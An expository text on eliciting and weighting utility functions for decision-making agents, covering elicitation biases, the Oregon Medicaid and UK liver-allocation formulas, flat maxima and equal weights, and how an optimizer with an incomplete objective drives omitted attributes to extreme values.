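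Utilities also depend on who is asked. Morimoto and Fukui found that patients with a disease gave it higher utilities than healthy volunteers or patients with other diseases did. Patients know more about living with the disease, but they may also have adapted to it. Even with better questions, someone must still decide whose utilities a program should use.

### Certainty and probability questions

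Disagreements also appear when both questions are about money and risk. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1. In a certainty-equivalence question, the interviewer fixes a gamble, such as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and asks what sure amount would be just as good. If the answer is $400, then $400 has a utility of 0.5. In a probability-equivalence question, the interviewer fixes the sure $400 and asks what chance of $1,000 would be just as good. If the same person follows expected utility theory, they have to answer 50%.

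In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked the same people linked questions of both kinds. They varied the order of the questions and whether these concerned gains or losses, and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Smith and von Winterfeldt reviewed this and related work and report that certainty questions generally make people look more willing to take risks. Suppose the person above answers 65% to the second question, which gives $400 a utility of 0.65. An agent using the first utility would turn down a sure $400 for a 60% chance of $1,000, while an agent using the second would take the $400.

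Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random error can bias a utility function but would not produce the pattern they observed. They favour a shift in the reference point as the explanation. Once someone is offered a sure $400, they may see the gamble as a chance to gain another $600 or lose the $400, and the possible loss makes them more cautious. A standard gamble about health is also a probability question, with current health as the sure thing, so the same caution may help explain why its utilities are so high.

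One remedy, which McCord and de Neufville proposed in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), is to replace the sure thing with a second gamble. The interviewer could offer a 50% chance of $400 and ask what chance of $1,000 would be just as good. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1, an answer of 27% means that half the utility of $400 is 0.27, so $400 has a utility of 0.54. Smith and von Winterfeldt report that utilities obtained this way depended less on the probabilities in the questions. Later researchers either used the same probabilities in both gambles, so that any distortion of them would cancel out, or corrected people's answers with a model of the distortion.

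### Weights that ignore the range

A weight in an additive utility function applies to a particular range of an attribute's values. In the swing-weighting example, the weight on price was 0.08 because the cars differed by only $200. People often base their weights instead on how important an attribute is in general.

Suppose the car buyer says that price should have a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes 0.1 each. The Accord then gets 0.30, the Saturn 0.41 and the Cavalier 0.70, so the agent buys the Cavalier. These weights imply that saving $200 is worth seven times as much as raising performance from 5 to 8, so the buyer would not pay even $29 for the better performance. The buyer probably did not intend this.

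A weight of 0.7 might be reasonable if the prices ranged over $8,000, but the actual range is one-fortieth of that. Monat shrinks each weight in proportion to its range and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Price gets a weight of 0.18, and the Accord wins by 0.82 to 0.18. The Accord is the worst car on price and the best on everything else, and the Cavalier is the opposite, so if w is the weight on price, their scores are 1 − w and w. The Cavalier therefore wins only if w is above 0.5, whatever the other weights are.

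People tend to adjust an attribute's weight only partly when its range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), using an index that is 0 if people ignore a change in range and 1 if they adjust fully. According to Monat, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct questions about importance scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and questions about how much of one attribute a person would trade for another 0.63 to 0.78. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing and trade-off weights responded more to range than direct weights did.

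Fischer's explanation is that a question works better the more it forces people to compare specific changes in different attributes. But even the better questions may not get people to adjust their weights enough. Monat calculates that an adjustment of 0.62 would lower the weight on price in the car example from 0.7 to 0.507, and the agent would still buy the Cavalier. Monat deliberately chose a difficult example, in which the options barely differ on a heavily weighted attribute, and acknowledges that poor adjustment often leaves the decision unchanged. A later section discusses how much errors in weights usually worsen decisions.

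Monat proposes keeping the general importance weights and changing the scales. Buyers name a terrible price and an excellent one from their own experience, and these become 0 and 10. In a test with 42 students and staff and slightly more expensive cars, this method favoured the Accord for all 42, and swing weighting did so for 41. Swing weighting also put the Cavalier above the Saturn for six people. Monat counts this as an error because the Saturn cost only $100 more and was better on everything else, but a buyer who cares about $100 could reasonably prefer the Cavalier. The new scales also have a range problem, because the participants' "terrible" prices ran from $22,000 to $60,000. If the excellent price is $18,000, a $200 saving is worth 0.5 points when the terrible price is $22,000 and less than 0.05 when it is $60,000. The importance weight would have to offset that tenfold difference,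 but the participants gave their weights without considering any range.

### Weights that grow with detail

Splitting an objective into more attributes can also increase its weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes in all. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options. In an example that Smith and von Winterfeldt take from this line of work, job security gets more weight when it is split into two attributes, the stability of the firm and the security of one's own position.

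*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models this by supposing that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose someone comparing jobs on security, pay and interest thinks security deserves 20% of the weight, but moves only halfway from equal weights to the ones they think are right. Security starts at 33% and ends at 27%. If security is split in two, making four attributes, its parts together start at 50% and end at 35%. If the bias has this form, an analyst can estimate how far people adjust and correct the weights.

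Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups cannot show that individuals are biased. Average weights tend towards equality even when no single person's weights are equal, so giving an objective more attributes raises its average share of the weight. This weakens the inference from group results to individuals, but it doesn't remove the problem for a utility function built from many people's averaged answers, because those averages still depend on how the attributes were listed.

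Another error comes from asking about an indirect measure. In an experiment that Smith and von Winterfeldt describe, one group weighed the cost of pollution control against illnesses caused by pollution, and another weighed it against emissions. The second group gave emissions more weight than their effect on illness justified, according to a model linking the two. Asking about illness avoids the error, but the program then needs a model of how emissions cause illness, and that model may be uncertain or disputed.

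### Are the preferences there to be found?

All these results fit a more radical view, that people often have no utility function for an interviewer to uncover. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that people work out many of their preferences while answering, and that the question affects which considerations they use. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal. Most people choose an 8/9 chance of $4 over a 1/9 chance of $40. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the $40 one. Asking for a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the size of the prize.

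If Slovic is right, no question measures these preferences neutrally, and averaging several methods does not recover a hidden true value. However, in five of six experiments that Monat reviews, Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found that weights did not respond to range at all, and they took this as support for a "true weight" that people carry from one situation to another. An agent needs the rate at which a person would trade money for something in particular, but such a stable weight could instead be a general attitude, such as "money matters to me".

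Decision analysts reply that a first answer is only the start of an elicitation. They ask the same thing in several ways, show the person any conflict and let them revise. Leonard Savage, who had violated his own theory on Allais's problem, treated his choices in this way. The gambles from the first section can be written as prizes on 100 numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
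|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, sure thing | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, gamble | $2,500 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, 34% chance | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice, 33% chance | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The other columns are identical in the two choices. Seeing the choices laid out in this way led Savage to change his initial preference. He held that people have to reflect on each case and decide whether to keep their first impression or accept the theory.

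This reply partly answers the objection, since people who revise their answers after seeing a conflict have better grounds for them, and a program needs a consistent set. But there is usually more than one way to remove a conflict. The person whose answers gave $400 a utility of 0.5 in one case and 0.65 in another could settle on either, and may lean towards the answer to whichever question came last. When a utility function is based on a single adviser's answers, as in the diagnostic program Pathfinder, it may represent one of several consistent positions the adviser could have reached.

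### Two formulas with surprising rankings

The state of Oregon and the UK's organ service published formulas that use such judgments to rank treatments or patients. Officials and doctors act on the rankings, so neither formula is an autonomous agent, but both show what can happen when people first see a function's consequences.

In 1989, Oregon's legislature set up a commission to rank the treatments that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, might cover. The state would pay for treatments from the top of the list until the budget ran out. The commission first used the standard cost-effectiveness rule, which divides the cost of each treatment by its expected health benefit (Hadorn, *Oregon priority setting process*). The resulting 1990 list placed treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches far above treatment for cystic fibrosis, according to The American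 Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991).

The best-known case is a comparison of dental crowns with surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal without treatment. In figures that Hadorn published in 1991, a crown cost $38.10 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. The surgery cost $4,015 and brought a benefit of 0.71 for 48 years. The costs per unit of benefit are

38.10 / (0.08 × 4) ≈ 119 and 4,015 / (0.71 × 48) ≈ 118

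The list ranked the crown just above the operation. Dividing cost by benefit is fine for maximizing total benefit on a fixed budget, and by that standard 105 crowns are about as good as one operation that saves a life. Many people reject that standard and think rescuing someone from death should come first. Others may accept it but doubt the crown's benefit score of 0.08. Oregon got its benefit scores from ratings, which make minor conditions look worse than trade-offs do. If the crown's score were 0.03, its cost per unit of benefit would be about $318 and it would drop far down the list.

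The data had problems too. The 1990 list was meant to follow cost-effectiveness, but Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, found almost no correlation (−0.08) between its ranks and published estimates of cost-effectiveness.

The commission abandoned the formula. It ranked broad categories of care, such as maternity care, by public opinion and its own judgment, and then ranked treatments within each category, with little regard to cost. By 1991 the list had 709 entries, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the legislature had set the cutoff at number 587, just above surgery for a slipped disc. Documents in HHS's *Medicaid* (1992) show that the federal government refused permission in August 1992, primarily because the plan would have discriminated against disabled people. It approved a revised plan the following year.

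The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, in use since 2018, ranks adults waiting for a liver. For each available liver, it estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with and without the transplant. The difference is the patient's score, and the liver generally goes to the patient with the highest one. Younger patients turned out to be at a disadvantage under this system.

The five-year limit explains much of this. Suppose a 30-year-old patient would live for 3.7 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 2.0 without and 4.4 with. Their scores are 1.0 and 2.4, so the older patient gets the liver, even if the younger one would have gained another 30 years after the first five. Most recipients survive most of the five years, so the scores depend mainly on how soon patients would die without a transplant. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan,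 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues traced the effect on younger patients to this limit. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had defended the score in 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on a young patient's long wait. A longer limit would count more of what young patients gain, but it would require predictions further into the future.

### Keeping the uncertainty

When people's answers are unreliable, an interviewer can record a range or a probability distribution instead of a single number. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr used a distribution in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). Their program starts with a distribution over utility functions, based on earlier patients, and updates it after each answer. It asks the question expected to improve the decision most, and stops when further questions would improve the decision too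 little to be worth asking.

In the example of the operation for blindness, suppose the patient's utility for blindness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Its average is 0.75, so the program would recommend the operation, which has an expected utility of 0.80. It could first ask whether the patient would refuse an operation with a 20% risk of death, which shows whether the utility of blindness is above 0.8. The chance of that is one in three. The average utility of staying blind would then be 0.85, so not operating gains 0.05. The question is worth 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Asking about a 30% risk is worth nothing, because the operation would be at least as good as staying blind after either answer. If the operation killed only 5% of patients, the program would not need to ask.

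This method needs a believable starting distribution. The program in Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier's *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) needs only bounds on the rewards. A policy's regret, for given rewards, is how much worse it does than the best policy for those rewards. The program picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, and asks questions to narrow the bounds.

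Suppose the robot at (3,1) has only two options, the detour and the shortcut, whose expected utilities were 8.42r + 0.948 and 4.13r + 0.756. The designer can say only that r, the reward per step, lies between −0.10 and −0.02. At −0.10 the detour is worse by 0.237, and at −0.02 the shortcut is worse by 0.106. The program picks the shortcut because its largest regret is smaller. The program's next question to the designer is whether r is above −0.06. If it isn't, the shortcut is certainly better and no more questions are needed, although r is still uncertain. If it is, the detour's largest regret falls to 0.065 and the program switches to the detour. A question about −0.0448, where the two options are equally good, would settle the choice.

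The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the bounds. An overconfident designer may set them too narrow and lose the guarantee, while very wide bounds let unlikely values determine the policy. The answers can also be wrong in all the ways described above. Still, both methods avoid spending effort on differences that would not change the decision.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a language model question people in ordinary language, for instance about what they like to read, and then predict their judgments from the conversation. The predictions were often better than those based on instructions people wrote themselves. Kunal Handa and colleagues combined such interviews with the Bayesian approach in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024). A language model suggests the attributes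 and writes the questions, while a separate statistical model tracks uncertainty about the weights and selects what to ask.

The 2025 and 2026 patient studies described above still used trained human interviewers. An interview run by a language model could include many more consistency questions than a clinic has time for, since the standard gamble took several times as long as a rating in Wang and colleagues' study. But if the model also suggests the attributes, its list determines how finely they are divided, and someone who gives job security more weight when it appears as two items may do so whether a person or a model wrote the list.

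## When do wrong weights hardly matter?

A wrong weight often loses an agent very little utility, although it led the car buyer who gave price a weight of 0.7 to the wrong car. Expected utility usually changes slowly near the best decision, so an agent can be some way from it and still do almost as well. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. In the 1970s, some psychologists concluded that people could often use equal weights instead of eliciting them. Others replied that equal weights work well for prediction but much less well for choosing between options.

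### Misplaced cutoffs

The treatment threshold from the first section is a cutoff: the doctor treats when the probability of disease is above it. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, worked out what a wrong cutoff costs. Let q be the probability of state 1 in a particular case. With the same four payoffs as before, act 1 beats act 2 by K(q − p*), where K = a + d − b − c and the best cutoff, p*, is the earlier threshold, (d − c)/K. An agent that uses another cutoff, p, picks the wrong act only when q lies between p and p*. The mistake costs nothing if q is right at p*, and the cost rises steadily to K|p − p*| as q approaches p. If all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average loss is the area of a triangle with base |p − p*| and height K|p − p*|:

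loss = ½K(p − p*)²

Because the loss grows with the square of the error in the cutoff, halving that error cuts the loss to a quarter. Suppose a correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Then K is 2, the best cutoff is 1/2, and the loss from using a cutoff p is (p − ½)². The best cutoff scores 3/4 on average. A cutoff of 1/4 or 3/4 loses 1/16, about 8% of that score, and anything in between loses less. Even an agent that picks a new cutoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for every decision loses only 1/12 on average, about 11% of the best score.

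These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is. An agent that ignores the evidence and always picks the same act earns 1/2, so using the evidence adds only 1/4, and a cutoff of 3/4 loses a quarter of that value. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest measuring losses against this smaller range. The percentages also depend on the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every payoff would shrink the loss from 8% to 0.6% without changing the agent's preferences. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also acknowledge that a small percentage of a very large sum is still a lot of money.

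The loss also depends on which cases come up. In the treatment example, K is 85 and the best cutoff is about 6%. If a doctor uses 12% instead and every probability of disease is equally likely, the average loss is 0.16 per patient, on a scale where treating a healthy person is a loss of 5. But if all the doctor's patients have a 10% probability of disease, the doctor treats none of them and loses 3.5 on each. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that wrong cutoffs do least harm when cases are either very easy or very hard. In easy cases both cutoffs lead to the same choice, and in hard ones the two acts are almost equally good.

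In some experiments, psychologists pay volunteers for correct answers, hoping that the payments will lead them to the ideal cutoff. When the maximum is flat, the payments give little guidance, because a volunteer who strays from the ideal loses hardly any money. Multiplying all the payments by ten makes straying cost ten times as much, but the percentage lost stays the same.

When the maximum is flat, wrong weights reduce the value of an agent's decisions much less than they reduce the accuracy of predictions about those decisions. With payoffs of 1 and 0, for example, agents with cutoffs of 1/2 and 3/4 earn nearly the same but choose differently in a quarter of all cases.

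The argument extends to problems with many possible acts. Suppose a forecaster is scored by the quadratic rule, which gives 1 − (1 − r)² if an event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, reporting r lowers their expected score by (r − q)². Someone who believes 70% and says 60% loses 0.01 out of an expected 0.79. But the argument assumes that every act is the best one for some probability. If an act is worse than another whatever happens, the loss from choosing it can be arbitrarily large.

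### Equal weights in prediction

Weights also have a flat maximum when the task is prediction. Suppose a university wants to use applicants' test scores and grades to predict how well they will do. The usual method, regression, finds the weights that best fit the records of past students. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared regression with two much cruder methods. One gave every predictor the same weight. The other drew weights at random 10,000 times for each data set, fixing only their signs so that a better test score always raised the prediction. For both, they first rescaled the predictors to have the same average and spread.

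Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the correlations between the predictions and the actual results. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be useless:

| | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
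| Students' first-year grades | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Two groups of judges predicted the grades of the same 90 students. On new cases, equal weights predicted the grades and the faculty ratings better than regression did, but not the psychiatric diagnoses. Regression can do worse because it also fits chance patterns in its sample. Dawes says regression may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to predict better than equal weights.

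The ellipses came from an experiment in which the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the three products. No weighted sum matches this formula exactly, but an equally weighted one came very close.

Simple mathematics explains why the weights matter so little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though the weights are swapped. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, calculates that scores based on equal weights correlate at 0.89 with scores based on true weights of 3:1, and at 0.83 when the true weights are 5:1. With two attributes, this correlation cannot fall below 0.71 unless the attributes are negatively correlated. It is higher when they are positively correlated, because an overweighted attribute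 partly stands in for an underweighted one.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proved a lower bound of this kind in 1975 and found it high for most applications. They added that equal weights use up no data, contain no estimation error and cannot reverse the order of the true weights. In a 1976 paper subtitled "It don't make no nevermind", Howard Wainer calculated that equal weights lose on average at most 2.1% of the variation that the predictors explain, if two true weights are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The psychologist Laughlin later found errors in Wainer's estimates of the loss, but Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, consider Wainer's conclusion sound as long as the attributes are positively correlated.

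### Choosing from the Pareto frontier

McClelland accepts all this for prediction but not for choice. An admissions committee doesn't need a formula to prefer a student with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5. The formula is useful when one student has the better score and the other has the better grades. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Removing the dominated options leaves the Pareto frontier, where an option that is better on one attribute must be worse on another. Two attributes can therefore be positively correlated across all applicants but negatively correlated among those on the frontier.

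Stillwell and Edwards show this with eight imaginary cars, which they gave random scores from 0 to 100 on four attributes. All the attributes were positively correlated, but four of the cars were dominated. Among the other four, two of the attributes had a correlation of −0.89. The choice came down to these two cars:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Equal weights | True weights |
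|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 | 77.25 | 65.1 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 | 66.25 | 78.7 |

The buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. With equal weights, the buyer would choose car 2, which is worth 17% less to them than car 3. Yet across the four undominated cars, the totals from the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.90. That is a good result by the standard used for prediction, but a buyer cares about how good the chosen car is.

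McClelland therefore measures the true utility of the option that the wrong weights select, as a share of the highest utility available. In his main example, there are many options with two attributes, and those on the frontier form a quarter of a circle:

x₁² + x₂² = 1

With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), which has a utility of 0.79. With equal weights, the agent selects (0.71, 0.71), whose true utility is 0.71, or about 90% of the maximum. With the weights reversed, it selects (0.32, 0.95), whose true utility is 0.47, or 60% of the maximum.

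These figures are easy to check with geometry. On a circle, the best option always lies in the direction of the weights, so the share of the best possible utility that an agent keeps is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the ones it uses. In this example, equal weights are 27° away from the true ones, and reversed weights are 53° away. This is another flat maximum, because the cosine hardly falls at first, and an agent whose weights are off by 10° loses only 1.5% of that utility.

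Other frontiers are more or less forgiving. McClelland replaces the exponent 2 with a number a, which makes the frontier almost a straight line when a is near 1 and almost a square corner when a is large. Equal weights always select the midpoint of the curve, where both attributes are 2^(−1/a). This is also the midpoint's utility, whatever the true weights are:

| Exponent a | Shape | Utility of the midpoint |
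|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | nearly straight | 0.53 |
| 2 | circle | 0.71 |
| 8 | nearly square | 0.92 |

Putting all the weight on one attribute instead selects the option at the end of the curve, whose utility equals that attribute's true weight. On a nearly straight frontier, ignoring the less important attribute is therefore better than weighting the two equally, unless the larger true weight is below 0.53. Equal weights never lose more than about 8% on a nearly square frontier, because some option is excellent on both attributes. McClelland thinks most real problems fall between these extremes.

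More attributes make larger losses possible. If the frontier is part of a unit sphere in four dimensions, equal weights select an option that scores 0.5 on every attribute. Someone who cares about only one attribute would then get a utility of 0.5 when they could have had 1.

Real cases can be this sensitive too. The Automobile Club of Southern California developed weights for 11 attributes of cars, and J. R. Newman used them to evaluate 24 models. By the club's weights, the best car scored 68 and the car selected by equal weights scored 59, a loss of 13%. Newman also tried weights based only on the order of importance, with 11 for the most important attribute, 10 for the next and so on. These selected the same car as the club's weights.

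Dawes and McClelland disagree about another case. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets. McClelland scores them from 0 to 1 on stopping power and on how little injury they cause, and finds that a weighted sum of these two attributes could select only three:

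| | Stopping power | Low injury | Selected when the weight on stopping power is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet A | 0 | 1 | below 0.33 |
| Bullet B | 0.28 | 0.86 | from 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Bullet C | 1 | 0 | above 0.54 |

For someone whose true weight on stopping power is 0.7, bullet C has a utility of 0.70 and bullet B only 0.45. If this person chooses using equal weights, they pick B and get 65% of the utility they could have had.

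Dawes presents the same case as a success for equal weights. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city council accepted the resulting bullet. The new bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury. That is a good reason to replace the old bullet under any weights, but it doesn't show that the new one was the best of the 80.

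Equal weights were not neutral either, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the list of attributes, as with job security in the splitting experiments. The policymakers had listed harm to bystanders as a third attribute, and its ratings were almost perfectly correlated with those for injury. Equal weights on all three attributes give stopping power only a third of the weight, which puts the choice on the boundary between A and B.

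### Knowing only the order

McClelland concludes that the weights usually don't need to be accurate if they are in the right order. On the circular frontier, if the true weight on an attribute is 0.25, an agent using any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 gets at least 95% of the attainable utility. But if the two true weights are nearly equal and someone puts all the weight on the slightly larger one, the agent gets only 71%, even though the order is right.

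Stillwell and Edwards report a 1973 simulation by David Seaver that supports the same conclusion. Seaver generated 1,000 options with five attributes and set the true weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. He compared the options' true totals with totals computed from weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are in the right order but much too even. The correlation was 0.97 over all the options and 0.96 over the 100 that were not dominated. With equal weights, it fell from 0.75 over all the options to 0.51 over the undominated ones.

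Researchers have proposed several formulas for turning a ranking into weights. If there are N attributes, the one ranked i-th gets a weight in proportion to N + 1 − i under the rank-sum formula and to 1/i under the rank-reciprocal formula. Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For the buyer who compared an Accord, a Saturn and a Cavalier, the order alone would have given weights similar to the swing weights:

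| | Performance | Style | Fuel economy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's swing weights | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Rank sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

All of these select the Accord. But the buyer has to rank the actual differences between the cars. A buyer who ranks price first, because money is important in general, gives it a centroid weight of 0.52. The Cavalier wins whenever price has more than half the weight, so the agent buys it to save $200. With rank-sum weights, price would get 0.40 and the agent would still buy the Accord.

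In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), Barron and Barrett tested the three formulas by simulation. They generated "true" weights at random, kept only their order, used a formula to turn that order back into weights, and checked whether the new weights selected the same option as the true ones. All three formulas were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and the centroid was the most accurate.

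*A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) objects that such results depend heavily on how the simulation generates the true weights. If every set of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, the centroid is by definition the average of the true weights for a given ranking, so its success is partly a result of how the simulation was set up. If the simulation instead draws each weight separately and then rescales them all, this favours the rank-sum formula.

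*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (2023) compared eight formulas with weights that real people had given. A formula that combines the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal ones matched those weights best, and making each weight 0.716 times the one above it did about as well on most measures. The centroid did relatively poorly. However, the study measured how close the weights were, and on a flat maximum, weights that are further off may still select the same option.

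The formula used to set weights can matter in practice. Stillwell and Edwards reanalysed a comparison of seven plans for desegregating Los Angeles schools on 144 detailed measures. Every formula, including equal weights, selected the same plan as the school board's full set of weights. They also reanalysed a comparison of six hypothetical nuclear waste sites. Of the 15 pairs of sites, rank-sum weights reversed the order of one, equal weights two, and rank-reciprocal weights five. Rank-reciprocal weights therefore did clearly worse than equal weights on this measure, although Stillwell and Edwards conclude that ranking beats equal weights throughout.

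Ranking attributes is also not always more reliable than giving them numerical weights. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) used a simulation to add random errors to people's judgments of weights. Under some conditions, judgments of how many times more important one attribute is than another still led to better decisions than rankings did.

### Errors that flatness does not cover

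The nuclear waste study also shows that experts may disagree about the right order. Ten experts weighted the seven attributes on two occasions. The average correlation between an expert's two sets of weights was 0.93. Between different experts it was only 0.39, and for one pair it was −0.27. A flat maximum makes small inaccuracies in each expert's weights fairly harmless, but it doesn't help decide which expert's order to use.

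According to Dawes and Corrigan, good prediction takes only two skills, choosing the right variables and adding them up. Their results concern the second skill. Someone who knew the subject had already chosen the predictors, and even the random weights had the right signs. If a model leaves out an attribute that matters, changing the weights on the others may not make up for it.

These results also assume a fixed set of options. On the circular frontier, an agent with equal weights gets 90% of the attainable utility when the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose someone adds an option that scores 0 on the first attribute and 2 on the second, twice the previous maximum. With equal weights its total is 1, more than any option on the circle, so the agent selects it. Its true utility is 0.50, so the agent now gets 63% of the attainable utility. A planner that searches for new options can run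 into this problem even if its utility function stays the same.

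## When does a small error in the function produce an extreme result?

The loss from a wrong weight depends on the options available to the agent as well as on the size of the error, as the example of adding an option to the circular frontier showed.

Consider an agent that divides a budget of 3 among three goods, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, for someone whose true utility is

U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃

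With logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. The best division is (1, 1, 1), with a utility of 0.

### Leaving out an attribute

If the author gives the goods weights of 2:1:1 instead of 1:1:1, the agent buys (1.5, 0.75, 0.75), because with logarithmic utility it spends in proportion to the weights. The true utility is then −0.17. Doubling one weight therefore does modest harm, about as much as losing 5.5% of the budget and dividing the rest correctly.

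The loss grows much faster as a weight approaches zero. Here the first two weights stay at 1:

| Weight on the third good | Amount bought | Loss of true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 3.40 |
| 0 | 0 | unbounded |

An author who forgets the third good has in effect given it a weight of zero. The agent spends the whole budget on the other two, and ln x₃ falls without limit. The same omission does much less harm if the agent can choose only from a short list:

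| Option | Written function, ln x₁ + ln x₂ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.4, 1.2, 0.4) | 0.52 | −0.40 |
| (0.5, 1.5, 1) | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The agent takes the second option and loses 0.40. It would have preferred to buy none of the third good, but no option on the list allows that.

More generally, when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (Russell, 2014, *Of myths and moonshine*). This happens in the example because the goods share one budget, so spending less on the third good leaves more for the other two. If the third good had its own budget, the agent would gain nothing by cutting it.

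*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about a robot that maximizes a function of only some of the attributes a person cares about. In the model, more of any attribute is always better for the person but uses up a shared resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

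Reducing an attribute to its lowest level does not always do much harm. If the person's utility were √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, the agent would still buy none of the third good, but utility would fall only from 3 to 2.45. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem therefore also requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any incomplete function and any level of utility, however low, the agent ends up at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

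The logarithmic example meets this condition if the attributes are the logarithms of the amounts. When the agent has to buy at least 0.1 of the third good, omitting that good from its utility function lowers true utility by 1.56. When the minimum is 0.01, the loss is 3.80, and it grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. The condition fails if the true utility is simply x₁ + x₂ + x₃, because every way of spending the budget then has a utility of 3 and the omission causes no loss.

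Diminishing returns usually make the condition hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but write only the first two into its objective. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This is the four-dimensional version of McClelland's circle. The best total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. If no attribute can fall below zero, the recommender instead reaches 7.07 on each of the first two and 0 on the others, for a total of 14.1, which is 29% below the best.

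### The optimizer's curse

Even a function that includes every attribute will score some options too high and others too low. An agent that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one that is scored too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of a checkout lane that turns out slower than expected.

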